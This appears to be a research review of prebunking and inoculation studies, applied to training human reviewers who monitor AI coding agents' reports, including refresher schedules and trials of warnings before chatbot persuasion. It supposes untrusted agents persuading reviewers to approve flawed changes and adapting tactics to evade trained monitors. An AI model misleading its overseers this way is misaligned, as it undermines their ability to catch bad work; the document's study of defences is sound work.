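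Another meta-analysis, *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, covers 40 studies and 85,373 participants. It reports almost the same effect on belief in misleading content (0.35) and a smaller effect on stated willingness to share it (0.23). But its outcomes cover only misleading content, so the result would look the same if participants had started to distrust everything.

Lu and colleagues' analysis has serious problems. In a letter to the journal, *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) argued that at least 11 of the 31 studies behind the misinformation figure and at least 11 of the 26 behind the figure for true information should not have been included, mostly because they had measured something else. They also found that the analysis used some data from the wrong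 experimental groups and some implausible guesses at sample sizes.

The journal published *Correction* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) two weeks before the letter appeared. In it, Lu and colleagues clarified their description of the methods, for instance by explaining that they had split a study's total sample equally when they didn't know the size of each group. They didn't revise any results. The dispute weakens the discernment figure least, because the letter's main complaint about that figure was that Lu and colleagues had left out at least two eligible studies. An effect of about 0.2 is therefore a reasonable but rough estimate.

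### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* to separate discernment from response bias. Their measure of discernment, the area under the curve (AUC), is roughly the chance that a participant rates a random true item above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Unlike d-prime, the AUC uses every point on the rating scale and doesn't assume that people's suspicions follow a bell curve. Their measure of suspicion runs from −1, for someone who accepts everything, to 1, for someone who rejects everything. These are some of their results:

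| Group | People | Discernment (AUC), before and after | Suspicion, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News* players, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| *Bad News* players, 2020 | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Control group, 2020 | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| *Go Viral!* players, 2021 | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| Control group, 2021 | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

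Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games make people more suspicious without improving their discernment. Their data support the claim about suspicion but are less clear on discernment. The AUC rose by an average of about 0.02 in the eight groups that played a game and hardly at all in the five control groups (averages not weighted by group size). Several groups had fewer than 100 people, which is too few to detect a change that small.

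*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four repeats of the 2020 trial of *Bad News*, each run by a team of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada, with 353 participants in total. The original trial used 18 false tweets and only 3 true ones, and its main analysis ignored the true ones. The students used 24 false tweets and 8 true ones. After the game, belief in the false tweets fell by d = 0.58 and belief in the true ones by d = 0.51. One team found a clearly larger fall for the false tweets, but across all four teams the game had no detectable effect on discernment. The data were about eight times as likely if the game made no difference to discernment as if it did. Even so, a trial of this size could easily miss an improvement of d = 0.2.

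Two larger analyses then reached opposite conclusions. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, re-analysed 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos made participants better at telling true information from false, and neither made them more suspicious overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* is a network meta-analysis, which compares many treatments at once, including ones that no single trial has compared directly. It covered 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation made people more likely to call information false but no better at telling true from false.

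### Why the analyses disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of studies. The network meta-analysis defines "prebunking" broadly, including media-literacy lessons, reminders to think about accuracy and even payment for correct answers. According to the supplement to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the analysis of immediate effects had received inoculation. (The total of 30,530 comes from a wider analysis that adds earlier and later tests.) Their d-prime was 0.002 higher than the control group's, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.14. This result is compatible with a small gain, no gain or a small loss, so it doesn't establish that inoculation brings no improvement.

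Simchon and colleagues have far more data on inoculation itself, but all of it comes from their own extended research group. In *Helping people spot misinformation* (Stafford, 2025), the psychologist Tom Stafford points out that if the experiments share a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically obvious warning signs, adding more of them doesn't correct it. Thirty-three similar experiments therefore shouldn't count for 33 times as much as one contrary result from another laboratory.

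The choice of test items can also create an apparent improvement. In the 2019 survey of *Bad News* players, the researchers wrote three false items, each using a technique from the game, and took two true items from global news events. Many players had presumably already heard about those events. Becoming more suspicious would reduce their belief in familiar news much less than their belief in a strange new claim, so the game would seem to have improved their judgement. This may be why Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found no improvement when the true and false items were comparable. If most of the items in a test are false, participants may also become suspicious because they notice the imbalance.

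Finally, the measured benefit depends on the statistical model. Many studies define discernment as the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones, and this difference can grow when only suspicion has changed. For example, a trusting person might flag 16% of misleading items and 2% of sound ones, a difference of 14 percentage points. If she lowers her threshold and flags 69% and 31%, the difference grows to 38 points, although her d-prime is 1 in both cases.

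The re-analyses avoid this error but handle the ratings differently. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham tested each study separately, which makes it easy to miss a small effect. Simchon and colleagues used a model that pools data across experiments, so it can detect a small gain that recurs. The network meta-analysis converted ratings into true-or-false judgements, treated answers at the exact middle of a scale as missing, and left out participants who had given them. The overall loss was 28%, and the people who answer "not sure" may well be the ones whom training affects most.

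The evidence better supports a small improvement in discernment, at least for items that use the techniques people have just learned about. Simchon and colleagues tested this directly with a large sample, and even the figures from the critical re-analysis tend slightly in the same direction. Simchon and colleagues' other conclusion, that suspicion doesn't rise, is less well supported. Four replications by outside researchers found a clear rise after people played *Bad News*, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found the same in most of the earlier trials of the games when they re-analysed them.

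Not every kind of prebunking leads people to reject true statements. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that a lesson about judging accuracy didn't have this effect and helped only a little. The lesson made people slightly better at judging false statements against climate action (d = 0.11), but no better at judging false statements in favour of it or true statements on either side.

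In *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) describe a meta-analysis they are preparing with signal detection theory, which may give a more independent answer. In June 2025 they considered it unclear whether interventions against misinformation improve discernment or just increase scepticism. They had collected 13 experiments by then, mostly on warning labels and media literacy and none on inoculation.

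For a monitor, the two readings differ mainly in the number of false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags 60% of misleading outputs and 20% of sound ones, as in the earlier example, and 10 of 1,000 outputs are misleading. An improvement in discernment of d = 0.2 would raise her d-prime by 0.12 if individual scores vary as much as in that example. The network meta-analysis instead implies that her threshold would move by about 0.1 and her d-prime would stay the same.

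| | Flags misleading | Flags sound | Sound outputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 198 of 990 |
| Small gain in discernment | 64% | 20% | 198 of 990 |
| Small rise in suspicion | 64% | 23% | 228 of 990 |

Either way, she would catch about 4 more of every 100 misleading outputs, which is less than one extra catch in her 1,000 outputs. If the training only makes her more suspicious, she would also raise 30 more false alarms.

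### Trials outside the laboratory

The YouTube campaign tested whether prebunking videos work on people who are waiting for a different video to start. It showed the videos to about 5.4 million users. Within a day, YouTube asked some of them, and similar users who hadn't seen the videos, a single multiple-choice question about which technique an invented post used. More than 22,000 people answered, and those who had seen the videos chose the right technique about 5 percentage points more often.

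This gain is useful for an advert that costs a few cents a view, because a small effect can matter across millions of people. An employer with fifty reviewers lacks that scale but can afford to give them a much longer lesson. The question also tested only whether people could name a trick, not whether they could resist it.

A later trial on Instagram in Britain used a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. Viewers were 21 percentage points more likely than other users to spot manipulation in a headline, although only about 800 people answered the question. They were also more likely to click a link to learn more. Clicking is a behavior, but it measures interest in the subject better than resistance to manipulation.

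An experiment on climate change and genetically modified food measured a more relevant behaviour, what people chose to read. Inoculation made people less likely to choose misinformation, but it may not have undone the effect on those who read it anyway. That would be a discouraging result for monitors, who have to read the material whether or not they trust it. A code reviewer makes a similar choice when she decides how much to rely on the agent's report and how many files to open herself. A workplace trial could measure that choice by counting the files she opens.

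### Prebunking written by AI

Linegar and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write all of their lessons. They had developed the instructions in an earlier project, in which they gave a model examples of misinformation and relevant facts, had experts review its drafts, and revised the instructions in response. In that project, they found no evidence that the AI's articles worked less well than human-written ones.

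Voters who got the lesson ended up 0.32 points lower on the 10-point scale of agreement with the rumours than voters who got the unrelated material. The rumour articles moved voters without the lesson about 0.19 points towards believing the claims, while voters with the lesson moved 0.13 points away. The lesson more than cancelled the effect of the articles, but the difference between the groups was only about 3% of the scale. Part of the effect remained when the researchers contacted the voters again after the election.

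The lesson also lowered agreement with rumours on a topic it hadn't covered, by 0.48 points. Linegar and colleagues take this as evidence of broader resistance. It could also reflect a general reluctance to believe bad news about elections, which the trial can't rule out because it included no true reports of electoral problems. Confidence in the national election rose slightly, by 0.16 points, so the lesson didn't make voters more cynical about everything. But the lesson was meant to reassure voters about elections, so this rise doesn't show whether their judgement improved.

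The chatbot and the articles lowered belief in the rumours by similar amounts. Nearly 90% of participants used the chatbot, so the trial could have detected only a large difference between the two. Still, the result gives an employer no reason to build a chatbot for its reviewers before trying a written lesson.

If agents change their persuasion tactics, a trainer could use AI to write a new lesson the same day. She would first have to notice the change and find an example of it. Linegar and colleagues' model worked from known rumours and facts. The trainer should also avoid using the untrusted system to write the lesson, since it might leave out its own techniques.

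### From headlines to agents' reports

Participants in these trials usually judge a headline, a post or a short article. They can often find the warning sign in a few words, and they have nothing else to attend to. A reviewer also has to think about the code, so the same lesson would probably help her less than the trial results suggest.

The reviewer's expertise is a reason to expect more from training, because she can open the permission files and check the agent's claim. A member of the public who becomes suspicious of a headline about a New Mexico audit can do little during the trial except lower her rating. A modest increase in suspicion could therefore improve the reviewer's final decisions, if it leads her to check the work and she has time. None of these trials measured whether suspicion leads to checking and better decisions, because the task ended with the rating.

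Lay readers and reviewers may also start with different habits. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis of 67 papers, people without any training rated true news as much more accurate than false news (d = 1.12) and were better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. Extra suspicion would make that imbalance worse. Some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues instead accepted an agent's plan or passing tests on trust. More suspicion may be worthwhile for reviewers like them.

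Effort also matters. In the network meta-analysis, paying people for correct answers raised d-prime by about 0.20 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.31) without making them more suspicious. It was the only treatment that clearly improved discernment. Payment doesn't teach a technique, so some participants must have been able to judge the items better when they tried harder. A reviewer already has professional reasons to be careful, which might leave less room for improvement. But if her employer mostly rewards her for clearing the queue quickly, rewarding her for catching bad changes might help as much as prebunking does.

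The biggest difference is that nobody rewrites the test items to defeat the training. Researchers choose them in advance, and the false ones usually display the techniques from the lesson, so those techniques are a much better sign of falsehood than they would be in agents' reports. Training may help reviewers recognize particular techniques, make them more suspicious in general, or both. If an adaptive persuader dropped those techniques, recognizing them would lose much of its value, but general suspicion would still lead reviewers to question more of the misleading reports, along with more of the honest ones.

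## How fast the protection fades

Most prebunking trials test people within minutes of the lesson, but a code reviewer may not meet a misleading report until weeks after her training. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments on how long protection lasts, with 11,759 people in the United States. The researchers tested participants immediately, after about 10 days or after about 30 days, and gave some a booster at 10 days.

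### Text, game and video

The first experiment used a written lesson that warned people about a misleading petition and told them how widely scientists agree about climate change. Participants later read the petition, which suggested that scientists disagree, and estimated what percentage of climate scientists think humans are causing global warming. The petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80% among people without the lesson. Among people who had just read the lesson, it rose from 85% to 92%.

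In the second experiment, people played *Bad News* and rated the reliability of misleading posts. In the last three experiments, participants watched a video about emotional language and rated how manipulative they found a mix of manipulative and neutral posts. One of these experiments compared the full video (1 minute 48 seconds) with a 30-second version, which worked just as well.

The table gives the advantage of trained over untrained people as an effect size (d), with 95% intervals in brackets. The video figures come from the fifth experiment.

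| Lesson | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.90) | 0.38 (0.21 to 0.56) | 0.28 (0.09 to 0.47) | 8 days, then 47 |
| Game | 0.78 (0.54 to 1.02) | 0.24 (−0.01 to 0.50) | no reliable effect | 5 days |
| Video | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.36) | not tested | 0.23 (0.09 to 0.37) | 81 days |

The half-life is the time it takes for the effect to halve, and it follows from any two measurements:

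half-life = days between tests × ln 2 ÷ ln(earlier d ÷ later d)

For the first eight days after the text lesson, this is 8 × 0.693 ÷ ln(0.739 ÷ 0.384), or a little over 8 days.

The table can't show which format's protection lasts longest, because the three lessons also differed in content and in how their effects were measured. The text dealt with one specific claim, the video with one technique and the game with six. Maertens and colleagues suspect that specific lessons are easier to remember, and they cite an earlier trial in which the effect of text faded faster than that of a game when both taught techniques. The game's effect in the table was measured only by a fall in the ratings of misleading posts, so some of it may have been general suspicion.

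### The shape of the curve

The effect of the text lesson faded quickly at first and then more slowly. It fell by 0.36 in the first eight days and by only 0.10 in the next three weeks, which left 0.28 on day 29. If it had kept halving every eight days, 0.07 would have been left. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found a similar pattern in the 1880s when he memorised lists of nonsense syllables. He forgot most of a list within a day and the rest much more slowly.

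Maertens and colleagues compare the decline to an exponential forgetting curve. An exponential curve has a constant half-life, but the text lesson's half-life seems to get longer. The intervals are too wide to be sure of this, because an effect that started at 0.68 and halved every 18 days would fall within all three.

The half-lives are just as uncertain. Even if the estimates of the immediate effects were exactly right, the first half-life for text could be anything from about 4 to 20 days. The game's could be as long as 14 days, or its effect could have vanished by day 9. The video's could be as short as 17 days, or its effect might not fade at all.

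McGuire expected protection against new arguments to grow for a while after training, as people thought of their own defences. Maertens and colleagues saw no such growth, but none of their experiments tested quite what McGuire had predicted. The text experiment tested people on the same petition that the lesson had refuted, and the game and video taught techniques rather than defending a belief.

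### Why the video seemed to last

Everyone in the fifth experiment rated posts right after the first video and again 29 days later. The first round of ratings may have made the lesson last longer, because using something you have just learned helps you remember it.

In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) had some participants rate posts straight after watching a training video, while others only watched it. After 48 hours, those who had rated posts straight away were still better than untrained people at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.42), but those who had only watched the video were not (d = 0.01). A second experiment, which used a game instead of a video, gave very similar results.

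The effect of *Bad News* also lasted longer with regular tests. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) found that it lasted at least three months when players took regular tests, but was no longer reliable after two months in another experiment without them. The groups were small, with 151 and 194 people. There was no sign in a third experiment that players had simply memorised the answers.

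The 81-day half-life therefore probably applies only to people who practise immediately. This also explains an apparent contradiction in the 2025 paper. According to its abstract, video protects people for a month, but according to its discussion, the effect stops being statistically significant within two weeks without a booster. Maertens and colleagues themselves count the immediate test as a kind of booster.

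For a monitoring team, practice matters more than the format of the training. A reviewer who only watches a video about flattery might forget the lesson by the end of the week. She would be much more likely to remember it if she also rated ten invented reports right after the video.

### Results that point the other way

One field trial found no fading over a much longer period. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, polled the audience of the 19-second British Instagram video again after five months. Viewers were still about 22 percentage points more likely than a control group to recognise manipulation in a headline, almost exactly the same gap as at first.

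The video in the experiments by Maertens and colleagues taught a single technique, and without practice its effect stopped being statistically significant within two weeks. This casts some doubt on the suggestion that a lesson on a single technique is easier to remember.

A more likely explanation is that the two Instagram groups differed from the start. Instagram's advertising system doesn't allow full randomisation, the trained group included only people who had watched at least half of the video, and about 1% of users answered the poll. People who watch that much of the video may already be better at spotting manipulation, in which case the gap would last five months even if nobody remembered the video. So the trial is weak evidence that a team can do without refreshers.

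Other follow-ups also show effects fading over weeks. In the 2024 study *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, American voters read lessons about false election rumours and answered follow-up questions about two weeks later. They still believed the rumours less, but the lessons' boost to their confidence in elections had disappeared. In their consensus statement on health misinformation, van der Linden and colleagues write that the effect of inoculation lasts a week or more without reminders and up to three months or more with them. They also cite digital literacy courses whose effects lasted three weeks and then faded.

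The effects of persuasion also fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. That is similar to the 38% that remained of the text lesson's effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), about 14% of the AI's effect remained after about ten months. But a coding agent can persuade its reviewer again with every report, even as the effect of the reviewer's lesson continues to fade.

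### Memory, motivation and boosters

Maertens and colleagues explain their results with a memory-motivation model. In this model, a lesson makes people want to resist manipulation and leaves them with a memory of how manipulation works. Motivation helps mainly by making people learn and remember more, so how long the protection lasts depends mostly on how long they remember the lesson.

The researchers measured memory with a 12-question quiz about the lesson. They measured motivation by asking people to rate statements from 1 to 7, for example that thinking about misinformation made them want to resist it. In all three formats, people who remembered more were better protected. This alone is fairly weak evidence that memory causes the protection, because a careful person will probably both remember a lesson and judge posts well. The boosters are a better test, since the researchers decided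 at random who got one.

People who repeated the text lesson after about 10 days showed an effect of 0.48 at day 29, compared with 0.28 for those who had read it once. The difference is promising but could be due to chance (p = 0.085). The game's booster was a new five-minute chapter in which players chose three techniques to review. It improved their memory of the game but had no detectable effect on their ratings at day 29. Neither the repeated lesson nor the new chapter made people more motivated.

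The fifth experiment compared several booster videos, each shown nine days after the original video. One booster was the original video again. A "threat" video used emotional music and warned people about manipulation without explaining how it works. A "memory" video explained the technique again but left out the music and the warnings.

| Second video | Discernment at 29 days (d) | 95% interval | Share of the immediate effect | Gain in memory (d) |
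|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.37 | 78% | – |
| Original again | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.38 | 85% | 0.33 |
| Threat video | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.40 | 87% | 0.10, not reliable |
| Memory video | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.58 | 149% | 0.27 |

Maertens and colleagues report that the memory video preserved 100% of the original effect, but they seem to have capped this figure at 100%. They calculated the other groups' percentages by dividing by 0.295, the immediate effect among all 5,703 people who took the first test. The same calculation with the table's figure for the memory video gives 0.440 ÷ 0.295, or 149%.

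The higher figure doesn't show that protection grew. Only 2,220 of the 5,703 participants were in the final analysis, and they may have been keener and learned more from the first video. A fair calculation would compare each group's later score with its own immediate score.

Comparing the groups with each other at day 29 is safer. The memory video's effect was 0.21 larger than the unrelated video's. With about 444 people in each group, this difference is roughly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

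One of these results doesn't fit the memory-motivation model well. Showing the original video again improved memory slightly more than the memory video did, but it hardly improved discernment. If memory were the main cause of protection, repeating the original should have worked at least as well as the memory video. The quiz may have measured the wrong kind of memory. One question tested whether people remembered the video's example of emotional language in a headline, but someone can remember the example without being able to recognise the technique in a new post.

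The threat video had almost no effect on motivation (d = 0.02), so we can't tell from this experiment whether more motivated people would have done better. John Banas, an inoculation researcher who reviewed the paper for the journal, doubted that such a video could ever have worked, because it gave people nothing to think through (published *Peer Review File*). An employer's monthly email telling reviewers to stay alert to manipulation would have the same weakness.

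### A refresher schedule for a monitoring team

The effect of the text lesson halved in about eight days, so a team that wants to keep at least half its initial protection should have its first refresher after about a week. The next gap can probably be longer. For people who read the lesson twice, the effect was still 0.48 three weeks after the second reading. If that reading had restored the effect to 0.74, the half-life had grown to about 33 days, and monthly refreshers would be enough.

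| When | What reviewers do |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | Take a short lesson on a few techniques, then immediately judge about ten invented reports |
| Day 7 or 8 | Go over the techniques again with new examples, then judge ten new reports |
| Every month after that | Do the same in about 15 minutes |
| Whenever agents change tactics | Take a new lesson and start the schedule again |

Each session should explain how the techniques work, since the memory video did better than the threat video. About half of the practice reports should be sound, and reviewers should learn which ones they misjudged. Van der Linden and colleagues note that such feedback can counteract excessive scepticism.

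Twelve refreshers in the first year would take fifty reviewers a total of 150 hours. Suppose they read 100,000 reports that year, 1,000 of them misleading. At full strength, a gain in discernment of d = 0.2 would let them catch about 40 more misleading reports than they would without training. The refresher schedule would preserve roughly three-quarters of this gain, or 30 reports. A single lesson that faded like the text one would average only about a tenth of its full strength over the year, which is 4 or 5 reports. Compared with the single lesson, the refreshers would therefore take about six hours of reviewers' time for each additional misleading report caught.

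In six hours, a second reviewer could instead check eighteen changes at twenty minutes each. If she picked them at random and caught 60% of the misleading ones, she would find, on average, about 0.04 misleading changes that the first reviewer had missed. On these figures, refreshers are a much better use of time than random second reviews, even if their real benefit is only a tenth of the estimate.

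These calculations assume that reviewers forget at the same rate as members of the public. Reviewers might forget more slowly, because judging reports every day gives them a chance to practise. However, 99 in 100 of those reports are sound in this example, and reviewers seldom find out about the misleading ones they approve, so they may mostly learn from daily work that nothing is wrong. The people who stayed in the trials until day 29 were also volunteers. Compulsory training would include unwilling people, who may remember less of it.

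The monthly interval is the least certain part of the schedule, because it rests on one group's result after one booster and assumes that later refreshers work equally well. *Countering the Forgetting of Novel Health Information with 'Social Boosting'* (2025) describes studies in which boosters sustained effects for at least 44 days, much less than a year. In their reply to the reviewers, Maertens and colleagues predicted that more than five boosters would make the protection last for many months, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, a team could move to a refresher every two or three months after the first half-year.

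The schedule also assumes that agents keep using the techniques in the lesson. If agents adapt how they persuade, a team that repeats the same lesson every month could still remember it well after agents have stopped using those techniques.

An employer could try to measure how quickly its monitors forget the training by delaying the refresher for a randomly chosen half of the team, then giving everyone the same test. But it would need about 400 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2. With 25 in each half, a single test would be very unlikely to detect a difference that small, so an employer with a small team would have to combine results from many tests or pool them with other employers' results.

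## Trials of advance warnings when the persuader is an AI

Most prebunking trials use fixed headlines, whereas a chatbot can answer a reader's objections and raise new arguments. Several research teams have tried giving people a short notice before they talk to a chatbot. In the two trials with the clearest results, the notice removed up to half of the chatbot's influence. Other notices had little effect, and this seems to be mainly because of what they told people.

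### How persuasive current models are

The most thorough measurements come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of its experiments, 4,055 people rated their agreement with British policy proposals from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted about 15 minutes. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, AI models moved the ratings about 14 points further, elite competitive debaters 8.3, professional canvassers 6.9 and members of the public 4.7.

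The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 30%, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. People were very bad at noticing when such claims were false, and their sense that the other side had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. A coding agent's long, specific report may therefore persuade a reviewer whether or not its details are true, and capping its length might make it less persuasive.

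*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. But its search ended in May 2025, and the models it covered ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 participants. Taken together, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

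These large effects depend on people having a conversation about the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use for three months. For the last eight weeks, some people's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved their attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation.

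The secret version was limited mainly by a lack of opportunities to persuade. Even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the people in that group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. A coding agent doesn't have this problem, because its report is about the change the reviewer has to approve or reject. The open conversation is therefore the better guide to what a monitor faces, although a monitor, unlike a voter, can open permission files to check what the AI says.

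### Four sentences of warning

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a four-sentence advance warning on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. The warning told people that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they sometimes make honest mistakes but may also have other motives, that they "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and that they may present only one side of an issue. It gave no worked example, so it fell well short of prebunking.

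In the first experiment, people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, people discussed one of fifteen subjects, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with xAI's Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's initial view, or took a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale. Some people in this experiment also learned which side the model would take.

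| Warning | Cut in attitude change, out of 100 points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, general warning | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| Second experiment, general warning | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| Second experiment, warning plus the model's side | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |
| Both experiments, pooled | 2.06 | 0.73 to 3.40 |

Warnings that named the model's side were not clearly better than a general warning (p = 0.86), although the intervals are too wide to rule out a gain of a few points. If a general warning is enough, that would help employers, who can't tell reviewers which way an untrusted system will try to push them. A reviewer can usually guess the direction, since an agent that tries to influence her will nearly always be trying to get her approval.

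The warning also didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general. Trust fell by 0.83 points more with the warning than without it, but the interval runs from a loss of 2.35 points to a gain of 0.69, so trust may have fallen by as much as the warning protected attitudes. We can't tell from a question about AI in general whether people would still accept a good argument from the particular model they are dealing with.

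### What a 48% cut amounts to

Orchinik and Rand's headline result is that warnings cut attitude change by 48.1%. But people without a warning moved by an average of 8.42 points, and the 2.06-point reduction from warnings is only 24% of that.

Both figures are correct, but they are different kinds of average. Orchinik and Rand calculated the percentage reduction for each of 32 comparisons, such as the general warning on the minimum wage, and then averaged the percentages. Suppose a warning reduces attitude change by 2 points on each of two subjects. If people without the warning move 2.5 points on one subject and 14.5 on the other, the reductions are 80% and 14%. Those percentages average 47%, but 2 points is 24% of the average change of 8.5 points. The real calculation also gave more weight to more precise comparisons, and which ones count as precise depends on whether the reduction is measured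 in points or percentages.

The 48% figure is probably somewhat too high. Each single-topic comparison in the second experiment had only about 27 people per group. If the unwarned group in a comparison moves a lot by chance, the warning looks more effective, and the calculation also gives that comparison's percentage more weight because it treats it as more precise. This may be why the interval around 48% is so narrow (36.8% to 59.5%), even though the same effect measured in points is only about three standard errors from zero.

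Another bias works in the opposite direction. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. This drift, which no warning would prevent, probably accounts for part of the 8.42 points. A cut of between a quarter and a half is a reasonable reading of the two experiments.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a larger effect, measured in points. Their 1,500 British participants talked to a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, about one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among participants who saw no notice. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who first saw a card quoting the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. Participants who saw the card also argued back more and found the conversation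 more manipulative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had chosen policies on which AI was already known to be persuasive, so there was more influence to remove.

A shift of a few points matters more when people are close to changing their decision. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open conversation moved attitudes by 0.49 on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100. That changed whether people supported a payment of $1,500 a month in about 21 cases out of 100. At the same rate, Orchinik and Rand's 2 points would change 3 or 4 decisions in 100, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's 7 points would change about 12. A reviewer who has already found the missing permission check is far from approving the login change, so neither shift would change her decision.

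### A warning that lowered trust but not influence

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, got a less encouraging result with an article instead of a conversation. They had ChatGPT write a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up helping everyone. After reading it, people rated statements such as "these tax cuts would benefit all of society." A baseline group read a harmless article about a radio host instead.

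The first experiment had 603 participants in six groups. Before reading an article, one group read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems pick up human biases and can make false statements. Spearing and colleagues call this a source-focused inoculation because it attacks the credibility of AI rather than teaching people about a persuasive technique. It also didn't refute a weakened example, so it was closer to a long advance warning than to full prebunking. Another group read ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A third read a passage meant to increase their trust in AI.

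The inoculation lowered trust in AI-generated information by about d = 0.4, but it reduced the article's influence by only about 11%, well within what chance could produce. The disclaimer had a similarly small effect, and the passage praising AI changed neither trust nor reliance on the article.

In the second experiment, which had 620 participants, Spearing and colleagues added invented experts and statistics to the article. They also lengthened the inoculation to explain that AI can make up evidence and that people with something to gain can use it to mislead others. Instead of the inoculation, one group read a 77-word debunking after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The last column of the table and the effect size for the combination were calculated from the published test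 statistics.

| Defence | Reduction in reliance on the article (d) | Share of the article's influence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation before | 0.25, not significant | 30% |
| Debunking after | 0.36 | 43% |
| Both | about 0.65 | 76% |

Debunking clearly helped, while the result for inoculation just missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). The difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), so these results don't show that only debunking works. The best estimate is that about a quarter of the article's influence remained in people who got both. Spearing and colleagues write that the combination eliminated the influence entirely, but they found only that these people were not significantly different from people who had never read the article.

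### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict comes from group size. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card had an effect of d = 0.25, the same as the inoculation in Spearing and colleagues' second experiment. The card was tested on about 500 people per group, enough to make the result clear. The inoculation was tested on about 100 per group, so the true cut in that experiment could be anything from zero to about 60%.

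The notices also differed in content. Spearing and colleagues' first passage was about unreliability, so a reader might still assume that the article was an honest attempt. Orchinik and Rand's warning and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card were about persuasion. According to persuasion knowledge theory, recognising a persuader's purpose makes people resist. Spearing and colleagues' longer passage did mention people with a hidden agenda, and it worked better than the shorter one, but the article had also changed.

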